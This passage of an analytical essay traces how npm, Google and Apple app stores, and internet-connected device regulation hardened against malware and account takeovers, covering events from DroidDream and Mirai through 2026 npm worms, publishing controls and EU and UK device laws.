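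Version 12 of the npm program made a bigger change to the defaults. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that install scripts in dependencies would no longer run unless the programmer approved them. Version 12 also blocks dependencies from outside the registry by default. GitHub had added part of this protection in February as an option, left off for compatibility, and made it the default within five months. The new defaults protect only people who have upgraded, and they do not stop malicious code that runs later, when the programmer uses the package.

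### Objections from maintainers

Many maintainers supported the September plan. Samuel Attard of the Electron project, which publishes more than 50 packages, welcomed the end of classic tokens but expected the move to be "quite annoying for so many people". Gooding (2025) collected the complaints in *Package Maintainers Call for Improvements to GitHub’s New npm Security Plan*. Wesley Todd wanted two-factor approval inside automated publishing, which GitHub's plan lacked. Companies that used Jenkins or ran their own build servers could not use trusted publishing. Eric Cornelissen predicted that developers who had to renew tokens constantly would save time by making the tokens too powerful.

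Jordan Harband doubted that shorter token lifetimes would have prevented any real attack, since thieves mostly use tokens soon after stealing them. That is true of Shai-Hulud, which spread within hours. But GitHub pointed out in *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) that attackers can also hoard stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. Shorter lifetimes help in that case if the tokens expire before the attackers use them.

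GitHub met several of these demands, though slowly. It added bulk set-up of trusted publishing in February 2026 and support for another build service, CircleCI, in April. In May it introduced staged publishing, which is close to what Todd had asked for eight months earlier. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains that an automated build can now place a release in a queue, where a maintainer has to approve it with two-factor login before anyone can install it.

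In June GitHub began freezing important npm accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address or the use of a recovery code, to give the real owner time to react. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quoted a critic who had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. A password reset would then have let him ship code to roughly 70,000 companies, and the freeze would not have helped the author, who no longer received the warnings. The critic wanted authors to sign packages with their own keys. npm has declined to adopt this for a decade on the grounds that it would deter contributors, which fits Anderson's point about courting developers. Another commenter replied that Linux distributions are safe less because of signatures than because few people can publish and releases are delayed. npm can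 also delay releases, but it can hardly limit publishing to a few people.

### From stolen tokens to hijacked builds

Takeovers continued in 2026. Rojas reports that in March, attackers used a hijacked maintainer account to compromise axios, a package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) cites the case as proof that no publishing system can protect a maintainer whom an attacker has deceived.

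Attackers also learned to use trusted publishing. On 11 May, a worm published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes through the project's trusted pipeline. An outside researcher noticed within twenty minutes. Provenance proves which workflow built a package, but not that the workflow was free of malicious code (AppSec Santa, 2026). In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

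The ChainDrop worm of early August started from compromised GitHub accounts. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted more than 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gave a higher figure. By October, Trent (2026) was describing such attacks as ordinary in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

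Trusted publishing also had a flaw. npm identified a repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted a repository that had not yet published through npm, a stranger could register the old name and inherit the right to publish. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw. A maintainer had asked for a check of the permanent number in September 2025. Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June 2026, and on 2 October GitHub announced that unused trusted publishing settings would expire after 48 hours.

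Staged publishing would make most of these attacks harder, because an attacker who controls the build would still need a person to approve the release with a second factor. But maintainers have to opt in, and InfoQ found adoption uneven. GitHub has been quicker to change defaults in its build service. From 2 December 2026, it blocks one trigger by default in public repositories. Attackers had often used that trigger to run their own code with a project's privileges.

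### A check before release

In April 2026, GitHub explained why it had people confirm each malware detection before removing a package. With 30,000 packages a day, a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would disrupt about 300 honest releases daily. GitHub put the number of malicious packages at "hundreds" a day. If there were 300 and the scanner caught 90% of them, it would block 270 malicious packages and 297 honest ones, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes.

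Less than four months later GitHub introduced such a check anyway. On 28 July it announced in *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) that nobody can install a new package until an automatic scan has finished, usually after about five minutes. GitHub may then release the package, hold it for human review or block it. The announcement gave no starting date, but on 3 September GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) described the scan as already running. This mandatory vetting by software arrived sixteen years after npm's release, but within a year of Shai-Hulud.

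OpenSourceMalware, in *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, welcomed the change but criticised nearly everything about its execution. GitHub had published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. Makers of legitimate security tools must now permanently declare that their packages may resemble malware, which no attacker will do. The critique goes too far in treating a five-minute wait as incompatible with human review, because that is the usual wait for packages that raise no alarm, and GitHub can hold suspicious ones for longer.

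Doubts about the scanner soon proved justified. In September, the company Aikido Security found four new packages containing a worm that had passed the scan. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that the worm was the same file, with the same fingerprint, as one used in an attack that May, when attackers used a hijacked account to publish 639 malicious versions in an hour. Comparing files with known malware is the easiest part of a scanner's work. npm now screens packages, but this failure suggests that the screening is unreliable.

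### Whether account security counts as hardening

For most of npm's history, its owners checked who was publishing much more strictly than what they published, partly because reviewing packages takes so much labor. At ten minutes per package, reviewing a day's 30,000 uploads would take 5,000 hours, or 625 reviewers working eight hours each. Reviewing only the first version of each package would take less work but would have done little to stop the worms, which arrived as updates to packages that people already trusted.

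Protecting accounts makes abuse harder, so it is a form of hardening. Cable and Steindler's scale counts it as such, though Steindler is an engineer at GitHub. Its effect varied by attack. Two-factor login would probably have stopped the eslint-scope thief, who had only a password. It could not have stopped event-stream's new maintainer, and Shai-Hulud got around it with stolen tokens. Trusted publishing removes those tokens, but the TanStack worm got past that too. These cases understate the benefit of account security because prevented attacks leave no record. They do suggest that it delays attackers by making one method harder, and that they then find another.

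A registry for agent skills that copied npm's priorities could correctly identify every publisher and still distribute harmful instructions. npm's owners eventually added content checks, after worms had spread through genuine accounts.

### Detections and harm

Counts of malicious packages have grown enormously. OpenSourceMalware cites the security company Sonatype's total of about 1.8 million, with npm accounting for 96.6% of those found in the second quarter of 2026. But about a twelfth of the total came from one campaign, IndonesianFoods, which put more than 150,000 packages on npm within a couple of days in 2025. Most were junk that nobody had reason to install. Daily figures also differ, with Sonatype's data giving around 46 malicious npm packages a day earlier in 2026 and GitHub citing hundreds. Better scanners and broader definitions also raise the count, even when attackers do nothing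 new.

Harm depends on how many people install a package while it is malicious, and on what the code then does. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight packages from the MALFEX campaign, which began in August 2023. They were downloaded 40,000 times in three years, though some of those downloads would have been automatic copies that affected no one. ChainDrop's two billion monthly installs measure how popular its packages normally are, not how many machines were infected. The hijackers of Junon's packages also had wide reach but earned almost nothing.

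No one has published figures for actual losses over time, so any estimate of the trend in harm is partly a guess. Harm has probably risen since 2025, because worms now compromise hundreds of trusted packages at a time, but it has probably risen far less than the detection totals. Multiplying a package's downloads per hour by the hours its malicious version stays available would be a better guide to harm than counting packages. Axios is downloaded 100 million times a week, or about 600,000 times an hour. Even if only a tenth of those downloads were of the newest version, a compromised release would be downloaded more times in one hour than the MALFEX packages were in three years.

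## Mobile app stores run by Google and Apple

Apple opened its App Store on 10 July 2008, and its staff checked every app before listing it. When Google opened Android Market on 22 October that year, anyone who registered and paid a $25 fee could publish immediately. Google took about six years to add a check before publication, while npm took sixteen.

The two stores come close to a natural experiment on early vetting, but they differ in other ways. Apple makes every iPhone, delivers its security updates, and for most of its store's history allowed no other app store. Many manufacturers sell Android phones, and owners can install apps from outside the official store (sideloading). Android phones also sold slowly until late 2009, so counting from mass adoption instead of the store's opening would shorten each of Google's intervals by about a year.

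### From DroidDream to review before listing

Google's earliest defence worked only after people had installed an app. Cannings (2010), Android's security lead, described how Google could remotely delete a malicious app from every phone that had it. Google first used this ability to remove two apps made by a security researcher. The apps had misled people about their purpose but did no damage.

The first mass abuse came in March 2011. Attackers had copied legitimate apps, added malware called DroidDream and published the copies on Android Market. Engadget's *Google flips Android kill switch, destroys a batch of malicious apps (update)* (2011) gave early figures of 21 apps and 50,000 downloads. Google later counted 58 apps on about 260,000 phones. The malware could take control of a phone, send out personal details and download more code, according to Silicon UK's *Google Issues Android Security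 Patch, After Attacks*.

Cannings wrote in *An Update on Android Market Security* (2011) that Google removed the DroidDream apps within minutes of learning about them, deleted them from phones and sent out a program to undo the damage. Android's sandbox should have contained the malware, but DroidDream escaped through known flaws that Google had fixed in Android 2.2.2. Many phones lacked that version because manufacturers and phone companies controlled the updates. One reader replied to Cannings asking Google to check developers' identities and hold back apps from unknown developers for at least a week. Google adopted versions of both ideas in 2023.

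In February 2012, *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) revealed that Google had been scanning its app store with a service codenamed Bouncer. Bouncer compared each uploaded app with known malware, then ran the app on a simulated phone and watched for hidden behaviour. It also checked whether new accounts belonged to developers Google had already banned. Developers did not need approval to publish, so Bouncer counts as post-publication scanning. Lockheimer gave no starting date, but eWeek reported that Bouncer had been running for several months.

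Lockheimer reported that potentially malicious downloads fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. The store was growing quickly, so their share of all downloads probably fell further. But DroidDream had inflated the figure for the first half, and Google could count only the malware it recognised. In mid-2012 the researchers Jon Oberheide and Charlie Miller uploaded an app that let them look around inside Bouncer. Bouncer ran their app for about five minutes on a simulated phone that was easy to recognise. A malicious app could avoid doing anything harmful when it detected that phone, or wait six minutes before starting.

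Google disclosed in March 2015 that it was reviewing apps before publishing them on its store, by then renamed Google Play. Kim (2015), in *Creating Better User Experiences on Google Play*, wrote that the reviews had begun "several months ago" and that a team of experts checked for policy violations. Mandatory vetting on Android therefore probably began in late 2014. Apps still appeared within hours, and Kim reported no noticeable change for developers. Pocket Gamer's *Google is now reviewing all Android apps* described a combination of automated tools and human experts, and the speed suggests that the tools did most of the reviewing.

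Anderson's argument about courting developers implies that compulsory vetting would annoy them. Google avoided this by making its review so fast that hardly anyone noticed it. By then Android was also so widespread that few developers could realistically have left.

### What each layer checks

Review before listing is one of four layers of protection, and each layer can catch things that the others miss.

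| Layer | What it examines or limits | Android | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store review | The app's code and behaviour before listing | About late 2014 | July 2008 |
| Publisher identity | The person or company behind the app | 2023 for new Play accounts, then existing ones | Paid accounts under a legal name from 2008 |
| Checks on the device | Apps already installed | Scanner since 2012, called Play Protect since 2017 | No comparable scanner; Apple can revoke an app's certificate |
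| System permissions | What a running app can reach | Sandbox from 2008; requests during use from 2015 | Sandbox from 2008; more requests during use from 2012 |

Play Protect scans the apps on a phone, including sideloaded ones, so it can catch an app that starts to misbehave after review. Google said that at launch it covered 2 billion devices and ran more than 50 billion app scans a day, or roughly 25 per device. *Keeping 2 billion Android devices safe with machine learning* (Tetali, 2018) acknowledges that only the name was new and that the technology had protected users for years. Dating on-device scanning to the 2017 launch would therefore make Google look slower than it was.

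Permissions limit the damage an app can do, whether or not anyone recognises it as malicious. Lockheimer's example was a game that asks for permission to send text messages, which a careful user would refuse to install. But Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of the people they studied paid attention to permissions while installing an app. At that time, users had to accept every permission an app requested or go without the app. Since 2015, Android has asked about sensitive permissions when an app needs them, and users can refuse one and keep the app.

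In 2023, Google required identity checks for new Play developer accounts and let existing developers choose a deadline for theirs. Gluck (2023) also announced in *Ensuring high-quality apps on Google Play* that anyone with a new personal account would have to test an app with at least 20 people for two weeks before publishing it. Google presented the testing rule mainly as a way to improve quality, but it also makes throwaway accounts more work for attackers. Small developers struggled to find 20 testers, so Google lowered the number to 12 in December 2024, though it still requires them to take part for 14 consecutive days.

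### Where unwanted apps came from in 2019

The most detailed public evidence on where unwanted Android apps come from is now seven years old. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) analysed records from 12 million phones that ran one company's security software between June and September 2019. It counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus programs flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising as well as malware. About 18% of the phones encountered at least one unwanted app in those four months.

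| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of distinct app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Bloatware from manufacturers and phone companies | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Restored backups and copied phones | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
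| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play was safer than the other large sources but still delivered two-thirds of the unwanted apps, because it delivered most apps overall. Strict vetting might likewise make each skill in an agent registry safer while the registry remained the largest single source of harm.

The last column counts each file once, however many people installed it, but the first two columns allow a rough estimate of the risk per installation. Play had 67.5% of unwanted installs and 87.2% of all installs, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio for other stores was 1.8, so an installation from one of them was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play, compared with five times based on file counts. For manual installations the ratio was 15, roughly 20 times Play's, though Kotzias and colleagues point out that some people may have chosen those apps deliberately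 because they wanted what the apps did.

Stores outside Google's control also differed greatly from one another. About 0.7% of the app files installed from Amazon's store were unwanted, almost the same share as for Play. For Huawei's store, the share was 11.7%. This suggests that a store's own vetting matters more than whether Google runs it.

The sample overrepresents North America, Europe and Japan, where the security company had most of its customers, and includes few phones from China. Kotzias and colleagues could look up antivirus results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true share of affected phones was probably higher.

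### Why blocked apps do not measure safety

Both companies publish yearly totals of the apps and developer accounts they block. Google reported blocking 2.36 million apps that broke its rules and banning more than 158,000 developer accounts in 2024. Apple reported rejecting over 1.9 million submissions and closing more than 146,000 developer accounts that year. Google's totals for 2025 were lower, at 1.75 million apps and just over 80,000 accounts.

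Google credited its identity and testing rules with deterring bad developers. That is plausible, especially since it had banned 333,000 accounts in 2023, but the totals would also have fallen if reviewers had become less strict. A store that blocks 900 of 1,000 malicious apps reports ten times as many blocked apps as one that blocks 90 of 95, yet it exposes its users to 100 malicious apps instead of five.

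Many rejections also have nothing to do with malware. Apple's rejections in 2024 included more than 320,000 submissions that were spam, copied other apps or misled users, and more than 400,000 that broke its privacy rules. An app that is rejected, corrected and rejected again can be counted twice.

Rates are more useful than counts if the definition of a harmful app stays the same. Google reported that harmful apps rose from 0.02% of Play downloads in 2017 to 0.04% in 2018, but it had started to include click-fraud apps, which secretly click on advertisements. Without that change, the rate would have fallen by 31%. SecurityWeek reported Google's statements that in 2017 it removed more than 700,000 apps from Play and that people who used only Play were nine times less likely to get a harmful app than those who used other sources. The rate, unlike the count, measures what happened to users,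 although people who use only Play may also be more cautious in other ways.

### What Apple's reviewers missed

Apple's store had few known malware cases in its first seven years. The security company Palo Alto Networks had counted only five malicious apps there before XcodeGhost appeared in September 2015.

Xcode is Apple's program for building iPhone apps. Downloading it from Apple was slow in China, so some developers took copies from local file-sharing sites, where attackers had posted an altered version. The altered version secretly added the attackers' code to every app it built. Developers unknowingly submitted infected apps under their own names, and Apple approved them. One was a version of WeChat, the most popular messaging app in China. The added code collected details about the phone and could receive instructions from the attackers' server.

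Emails disclosed in 2021, during the game company Epic's lawsuit against Apple, showed that Apple's staff had counted about 2,500 apps infected with XcodeGhost and 128 million people who had downloaded them. Apple said it had no evidence that the attackers had used the code to cause harm. A similar problem occurred on npm in 2026, when the build process of TanStack, a genuine project, produced malicious packages. Checking the developers' identities would not have helped in either case.

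Fraud is harder still to detect because it may involve no malicious code. In early 2021 a man lost bitcoin worth about $600,000 to a fake app for Trezor, a device that stores cryptocurrency. The app's developer had submitted it as a tool for encrypting files and turned it into a cryptocurrency wallet after Apple approved it. That year The Washington Post judged nearly 2% of the App Store's 1,000 highest-earning apps to be scams, which had taken an estimated $48 million from users.

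Apple's reviewers had little time for each app in both 2009 and 2021. In 2009 Apple told the US communications regulator that it had more than 40 reviewers for about 8,500 submissions a week, and that at least two of them studied each one. If they worked 40 hours a week, each reviewer had about six minutes per app. By 2021 Apple had about 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, or about 12 minutes of one reviewer's time per submission. Eric Friedman, an Apple fraud engineer, had compared the review process in an internal message to bringing a plastic butter knife to a gunfight.

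Early app review did not prevent mass abuse, but it probably delayed it. DroidDream appeared 29 months after Android Market opened, and XcodeGhost appeared 86 months after the App Store opened. Review cannot explain the whole difference, because iPhone owners also received security updates sooner and ordinarily could not install apps from outside the App Store.

### Delay and control

Developers had to wait for Apple to review their apps. In 2009 Apple said it approved 95% of apps within 14 days. According to one independent tracker, the average wait was still almost nine days in 2015, then fell to about two days in 2016. Developers with an urgent fix could ask Apple to review it sooner.

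A company that decides which apps may appear gains power over competitors and over politically sensitive software. In 2009 Apple kept Google Voice, a telephone service, out of its store, which prompted questions from the US Federal Communications Commission. In 2019 it removed HKmap.live, an app that protesters in Hong Kong used to track the police. Apple said people had used it to ambush officers, while critics accused Apple of giving in to China. AI companies that run curated directories of agent tools will have to make similar decisions about competitors' products.

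Since March 2024, European law has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the European Union. Apple still checks the apps in those stores for malware and basic faults, but does not apply all of its own store's rules about content and business. A company can therefore check apps for malware without controlling everything else about the store that offers them.

### Identity checks beyond Google Play

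Google has been moving Android in the opposite direction. In August 2025 it announced that developers would have to verify their identity even if they never used Google Play. Google (2025) planned to start in September 2026 with Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, where "any app installed on a certified Android device" would have to come from a verified developer. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cited an estimate by F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, that certified devices, which ship with Google's services, make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

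Developers digitally sign every Android app with a private key, and a phone accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key. Under the new system, developers prove their identity to Google, list their apps and show that they hold the matching keys. When someone installs an app, a service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it, but does not examine what the app does.

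Google reasons that banned developers can easily return under new names. Kotzias and colleagues found some support for this in 2019. One developer of unwanted apps, iMobLife, had used many separate accounts so that its other apps could stay available if Google removed some. About 1.8 million of the phones they studied also had apps, including imitations of WhatsApp and Minecraft, whose signatures could not identify the developer because they were made with test keys that anyone could download.

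Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) justified the change with an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. The previous August, Google had put the figure at 50 times. Neither announcement explained the calculation, and both figures are well above the ratio of roughly 20 for manual installations in the 2019 data. Part of the difference may come from definitions, because Google counted malware, while Kotzias and colleagues also included advertising software. Sideloading seems much riskier than using Play, but nobody outside Google can check how much riskier.

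Open-source developers objected strongly. The campaign Keep Android Open complained that people would have to pay Google, accept its terms and hand over government identification to share an app even with friends. The app catalogue F-Droid warned that Google would become the gatekeeper for all Android apps, heise online reported. F-Droid builds many apps from their public source code and signs them itself, so it could not force volunteer authors to register or claim their apps as its own. According to Android Authority, F-Droid also pointed out that Google Play had repeatedly hosted malware, and urged regulators to investigate.

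Google made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can now share apps without paying a fee or providing government identification, and *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Google had raised the limit for these accounts from 20 devices to 50. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps from a computer or through Google's "advanced flow". *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) listed its steps: the owner opens the developer settings, allows unverified apps, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours. The owner can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. The wait is meant to disrupt scams in which a caller frightens someone into installing an app during the call.

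These exceptions contradict the claim that Google would block unregistered apps completely. But small developers will still lose users who are unwilling to change hidden settings and wait a day. Other alternative stores have accepted the system. Accrescent registered its own store so that it would keep working without extra warnings, and planned to adjust its rules for submitting apps.

The first stage was also narrower than Google had planned. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in the four countries for apps from participating stores. Seven stores are participating, including Google Play and those of Samsung and Xiaomi. Pogorelec reported that registered apps already accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide, so most users will have noticed nothing.

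Google plans to extend the rules to the same seven stores worldwide from January 2027, and to every other source over the following months. Until that later extension, the rules do not cover direct downloads from websites or independent catalogues, the sources Google cited to justify them. In December 2026, more than 18 years after its store opened, Android still did not require publisher verification for those apps.

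## Internet-connected devices

Anyone can build and sell a camera or router that connects to the internet, and no central registry decides which models may go online. Google deleted the apps infected with DroidDream from people's phones, but no company can do the same for every camera. A maker can publish a fix, but the owners of many older devices have to install it by hand. A shop can stop selling a model but can't fix the ones already in people's homes, and an internet provider can only block traffic or warn its own customers. Without a registry to set rules, most of the hardening had to come from law.

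Internet-connected devices spread gradually, so no single month marks the start of mass adoption. The intervals below start in August 2016, when the Mirai malware appeared. This makes the law seem to have responded faster than it did, because people had already owned such devices for years. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier botnet (a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls remotely) called Carna, which had used factory passwords to take over about 420,000 devices.

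### How Mirai spread

Makers often shipped every unit of a model with the same username and password. Mirai contained a list of 62 such pairs. One of its passwords was "vizxv", which opened some cameras made by the Chinese company Dahua.

An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that accepted Telnet, an old way of controlling a computer by typed commands. If one answered, the infected device tried ten of Mirai's 62 username and password pairs, chosen at random. When a login worked, it sent the address and password to the attackers' server. A separate program then logged in, identified the device's processor type and installed a matching copy of Mirai. The new copy looked for more devices to infect while it waited for commands. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could soon be infected again.

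The botnet emerged on 1 August 2016. It had 834 devices within a minute, about 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. In September it held steady at 200,000 to 300,000, and it peaked at 600,000 in late November.

Antonakakis and colleagues could count Mirai infections because the malware set the sequence number of each connection request, normally a random 32-bit number, to the address it was contacting. The two match by chance about once in 4.3 billion requests. The researchers recorded the traffic reaching a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses that receive traffic but don't reply. They expected about 86 chance matches in seven months and saw 116.2 billion. The requests came from 55.4 million addresses, but internet providers reassign addresses, so one device can appear under many. The researchers therefore counted how many devices were scanning at the start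 of each hour. That count peaked at 600,000, about 1% of the raw address count, which is a good reason to be careful with botnet sizes reported without a counting method.

Mirai's operators used the devices for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. A September attack on the news site Krebs on Security exceeded 600 gigabits per second. On 30 September somebody published Mirai's source code, and rival operators soon ran their own versions. One of these caused the November peak by exploiting a home-router flaw that required no password.

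By late February 2017 only about 100,000 devices were still infected with Mirai. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers soon after the November attack. Infections on Telefónica's network in Colombia fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company intervened. So network operators probably did more against the first Mirai in six months than any legislature could have, but they did not make the next batch of cameras any safer.

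### What each law requires

| Rule | Applies from | Months after August 2016 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB-327 | January 2020 | 41 | In force, amended in 2022 |
| European standard EN 303 645 | Published June 2020 | 46 | Voluntary; current version from September 2024 |
| UK product security regime | April 2024 | 92 | In force, under review |
| EU radio equipment rules on security | August 2025 | 108 | In force |
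| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2026 | 121 | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | December 2027 | 136 | Not yet in force |

The State of California's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) requires manufacturers to give each connected device "reasonable" security features suited to its function and the information it handles. If people can log in to the device from outside the home network, the manufacturer can comply by giving every unit a different factory password or by making the owner set up a new login before first use. Either measure would have defeated Mirai's original method. The law does not explicitly require security updates, and only public attorneys can enforce it. It also does not require online stores to check whether the software they offer complies.

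ETSI, the European standards body behind EN 303 645, puts a ban on default passwords among its top three recommendations. Makers can ignore a standard unless a law adopts it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the British government considered a product label, rejected it and decided that makers would take even the most basic steps only if forced. Many makers told the government that they would rather be regulated than compete on security. This is what one would expect from Anderson's argument about buyers, since a maker that spends money on security loses out to one that doesn't, unless both have to.

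The UK regime, enforced by the product safety regulator OPSS, took effect on 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and easily guessed ones, as OPSS's *Regulations* sets out. Makers must also publish how to report a security problem and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The regime sets no minimum length for that period, so a maker that honestly advertises a very short one complies. In August 2026 officials were asking companies how the rules worked in practice, as part of an interim review announced in TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026).

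The EU's Radio Equipment Directive has long governed wireless products. Since 1 August 2025, a year later than first planned, it has also required those that connect to the internet to avoid harming networks, to protect personal data if they process it, and to guard against fraud if they transfer money. Makers could not rely on the existing standard, EN 303 645, alone, as ETSI had described it as unsuitable to be the directive's harmonised standard. Following a harmonised standard gives a maker a legal presumption of compliance.

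The Cyber Resilience Act goes much further, covering software as well as hardware, although how far it applies to free agent programs is a separate question. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that its first duties began on 11 September 2026. Makers must now report severe incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The guide *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification. Reports go through a platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Before September 2026, disclosure relied mainly on companies sharing information voluntarily, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get Ready*. Organisations that look after open-source projects will also have to report, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates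 that their duty starts later.

The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to sell products with secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities for a support period of at least five years, unless people can be expected to use the product for less time. The Act doesn't mention default passwords directly, but a camera that anyone could access with the password "vizxv" would probably not meet the requirement for secure default settings.

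### The stalled American label

The United States has no national equivalent. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for wireless consumer devices, and later chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead it. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025, citing UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its test sites in China. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity adviser in the Biden White House, objected that the FCC could require UL to test only outside China. She argued in Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) that using UL was the fastest way to improve matters.

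UL withdrew on 19 December 2025, and on 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose an industry group, the ioXt Alliance, to replace UL. The FCC and ioXt still had to finalise how the label would work, 25 months after the FCC had created it. Even a working label would have depended on buyers looking for it and makers thinking it worth the cost.

### Devices already sold

A rule for new products leaves the old ones in use. The EU's reporting duty also covers products sold before December 2027, but reporting a flaw to the authorities doesn't fix the affected devices.

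How quickly the danger falls then depends on how quickly owners replace or patch what they have. Suppose that 15% of the remaining old devices leave service each year and nobody patches the rest. After *t* years, the share still in use is

$$S(t) = (1-0.15)^t$$

so S(5) is about 0.44 and S(10) about 0.20. On this assumption, 44% of the devices in European homes when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin will still be there in December 2032. Patching helps a good deal. If owners or makers also fix 10% of the remaining devices each year, the yearly factor falls from 0.85 to 0.765, and only 26% are still in use and unpatched after five years.

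Sales of new devices can hide how many vulnerable old ones remain in use. If the total number in use grows by 10% a year and 44% of the old devices remain after five years, they make up only 28% of the total, even if none have been patched. Someone building a botnet cares about how many vulnerable devices remain, rather than their share of the total.

The 15% is illustrative, and a constant rate is probably too optimistic for the oldest devices, because owners have no reason to replace a router that still works. *Am I Infected?* (2025), a study of a Japanese service that checks people's home networks, found 42 device models that had gone on sale between 2007 and 2016 and were no longer supported by their makers. After a warning, users often dealt with an unsupported device, but far fewer closed an open Telnet connection. Perhaps they understood "replace this" better than an instruction to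 change a network setting. People who volunteer for a security check are also likely to be more careful than most.

Attackers still target old devices. The security company Fortinet (2026) described Evooo1Bot, a botnet active since July 2026 that reuses Mirai's attack code. It exploits ten known flaws, the oldest of which dates from 2007 and affects a business telephone system. Another, from 2016, affects Netgear routers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reported that blocked traffic still included attempts to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. The two device types were routers and cameras, both of which Mirai had infected in large numbers ten years earlier.

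### The botnets of 2025 and 2026

Botnets grew after the early laws, which suggests that those laws did not greatly reduce the supply of insecure devices. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimated that a botnet called Aisuru had one to four million infected machines. Their employer, Cloudflare, protects websites from DDoS attacks. In November 2025 it blocked a 31.4-terabit-per-second attack from Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf, a record at the time. The attack lasted 35 seconds, according to Paganini (2026) in *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*.

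On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). That is about five times Mirai's peak, although the counts may use different methods. The November attack was about 50 times as large as Mirai's on Krebs on Security. Much of the difference in size probably comes from faster devices and home connections, so attack size is an inflated measure of growth in the supply of insecure devices. The number of connected devices has also risen greatly since 2016, and the infected share may not have risen.

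Attack figures for 2026 vary too much to show a trend. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 935 attacks of more than one terabit per second in the first half of the year, 805 of them in the second quarter, and 251 in the third quarter. Cloudflare suggested that the March operation might explain the fall, but the timing makes this doubtful, because the number rose sixfold in the three months right after the operation. Reflection attacks also surged in the second quarter. In these attacks, the attacker sends small requests to ordinary servers using the victim's address, and the servers send large replies to the victim. One common form nearly disappeared in the third quarter, which may account for part of the drop, though Cloudflare did not break down its largest attacks by method.

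Mirai's code stayed in use after its first operators stopped using it. In the third quarter, Cloudflare classified 46.5% of the attack traffic it blocked at the network level as Mirai traffic.

Two of the recent botnets bypassed the password rules. Kimwolf spread through residential proxies, services that rent out people's home internet connections so that customers can hide where their traffic comes from. Many cheap Android television boxes contain proxy software, often without the owner's knowledge. A flaw in the proxy services let Kimwolf reach other devices on the same home network that a router would normally shield from outsiders. The security firm Synthient disclosed the flaw on 2 January 2026. The disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets copied the method (Krebs on Security, 2026).

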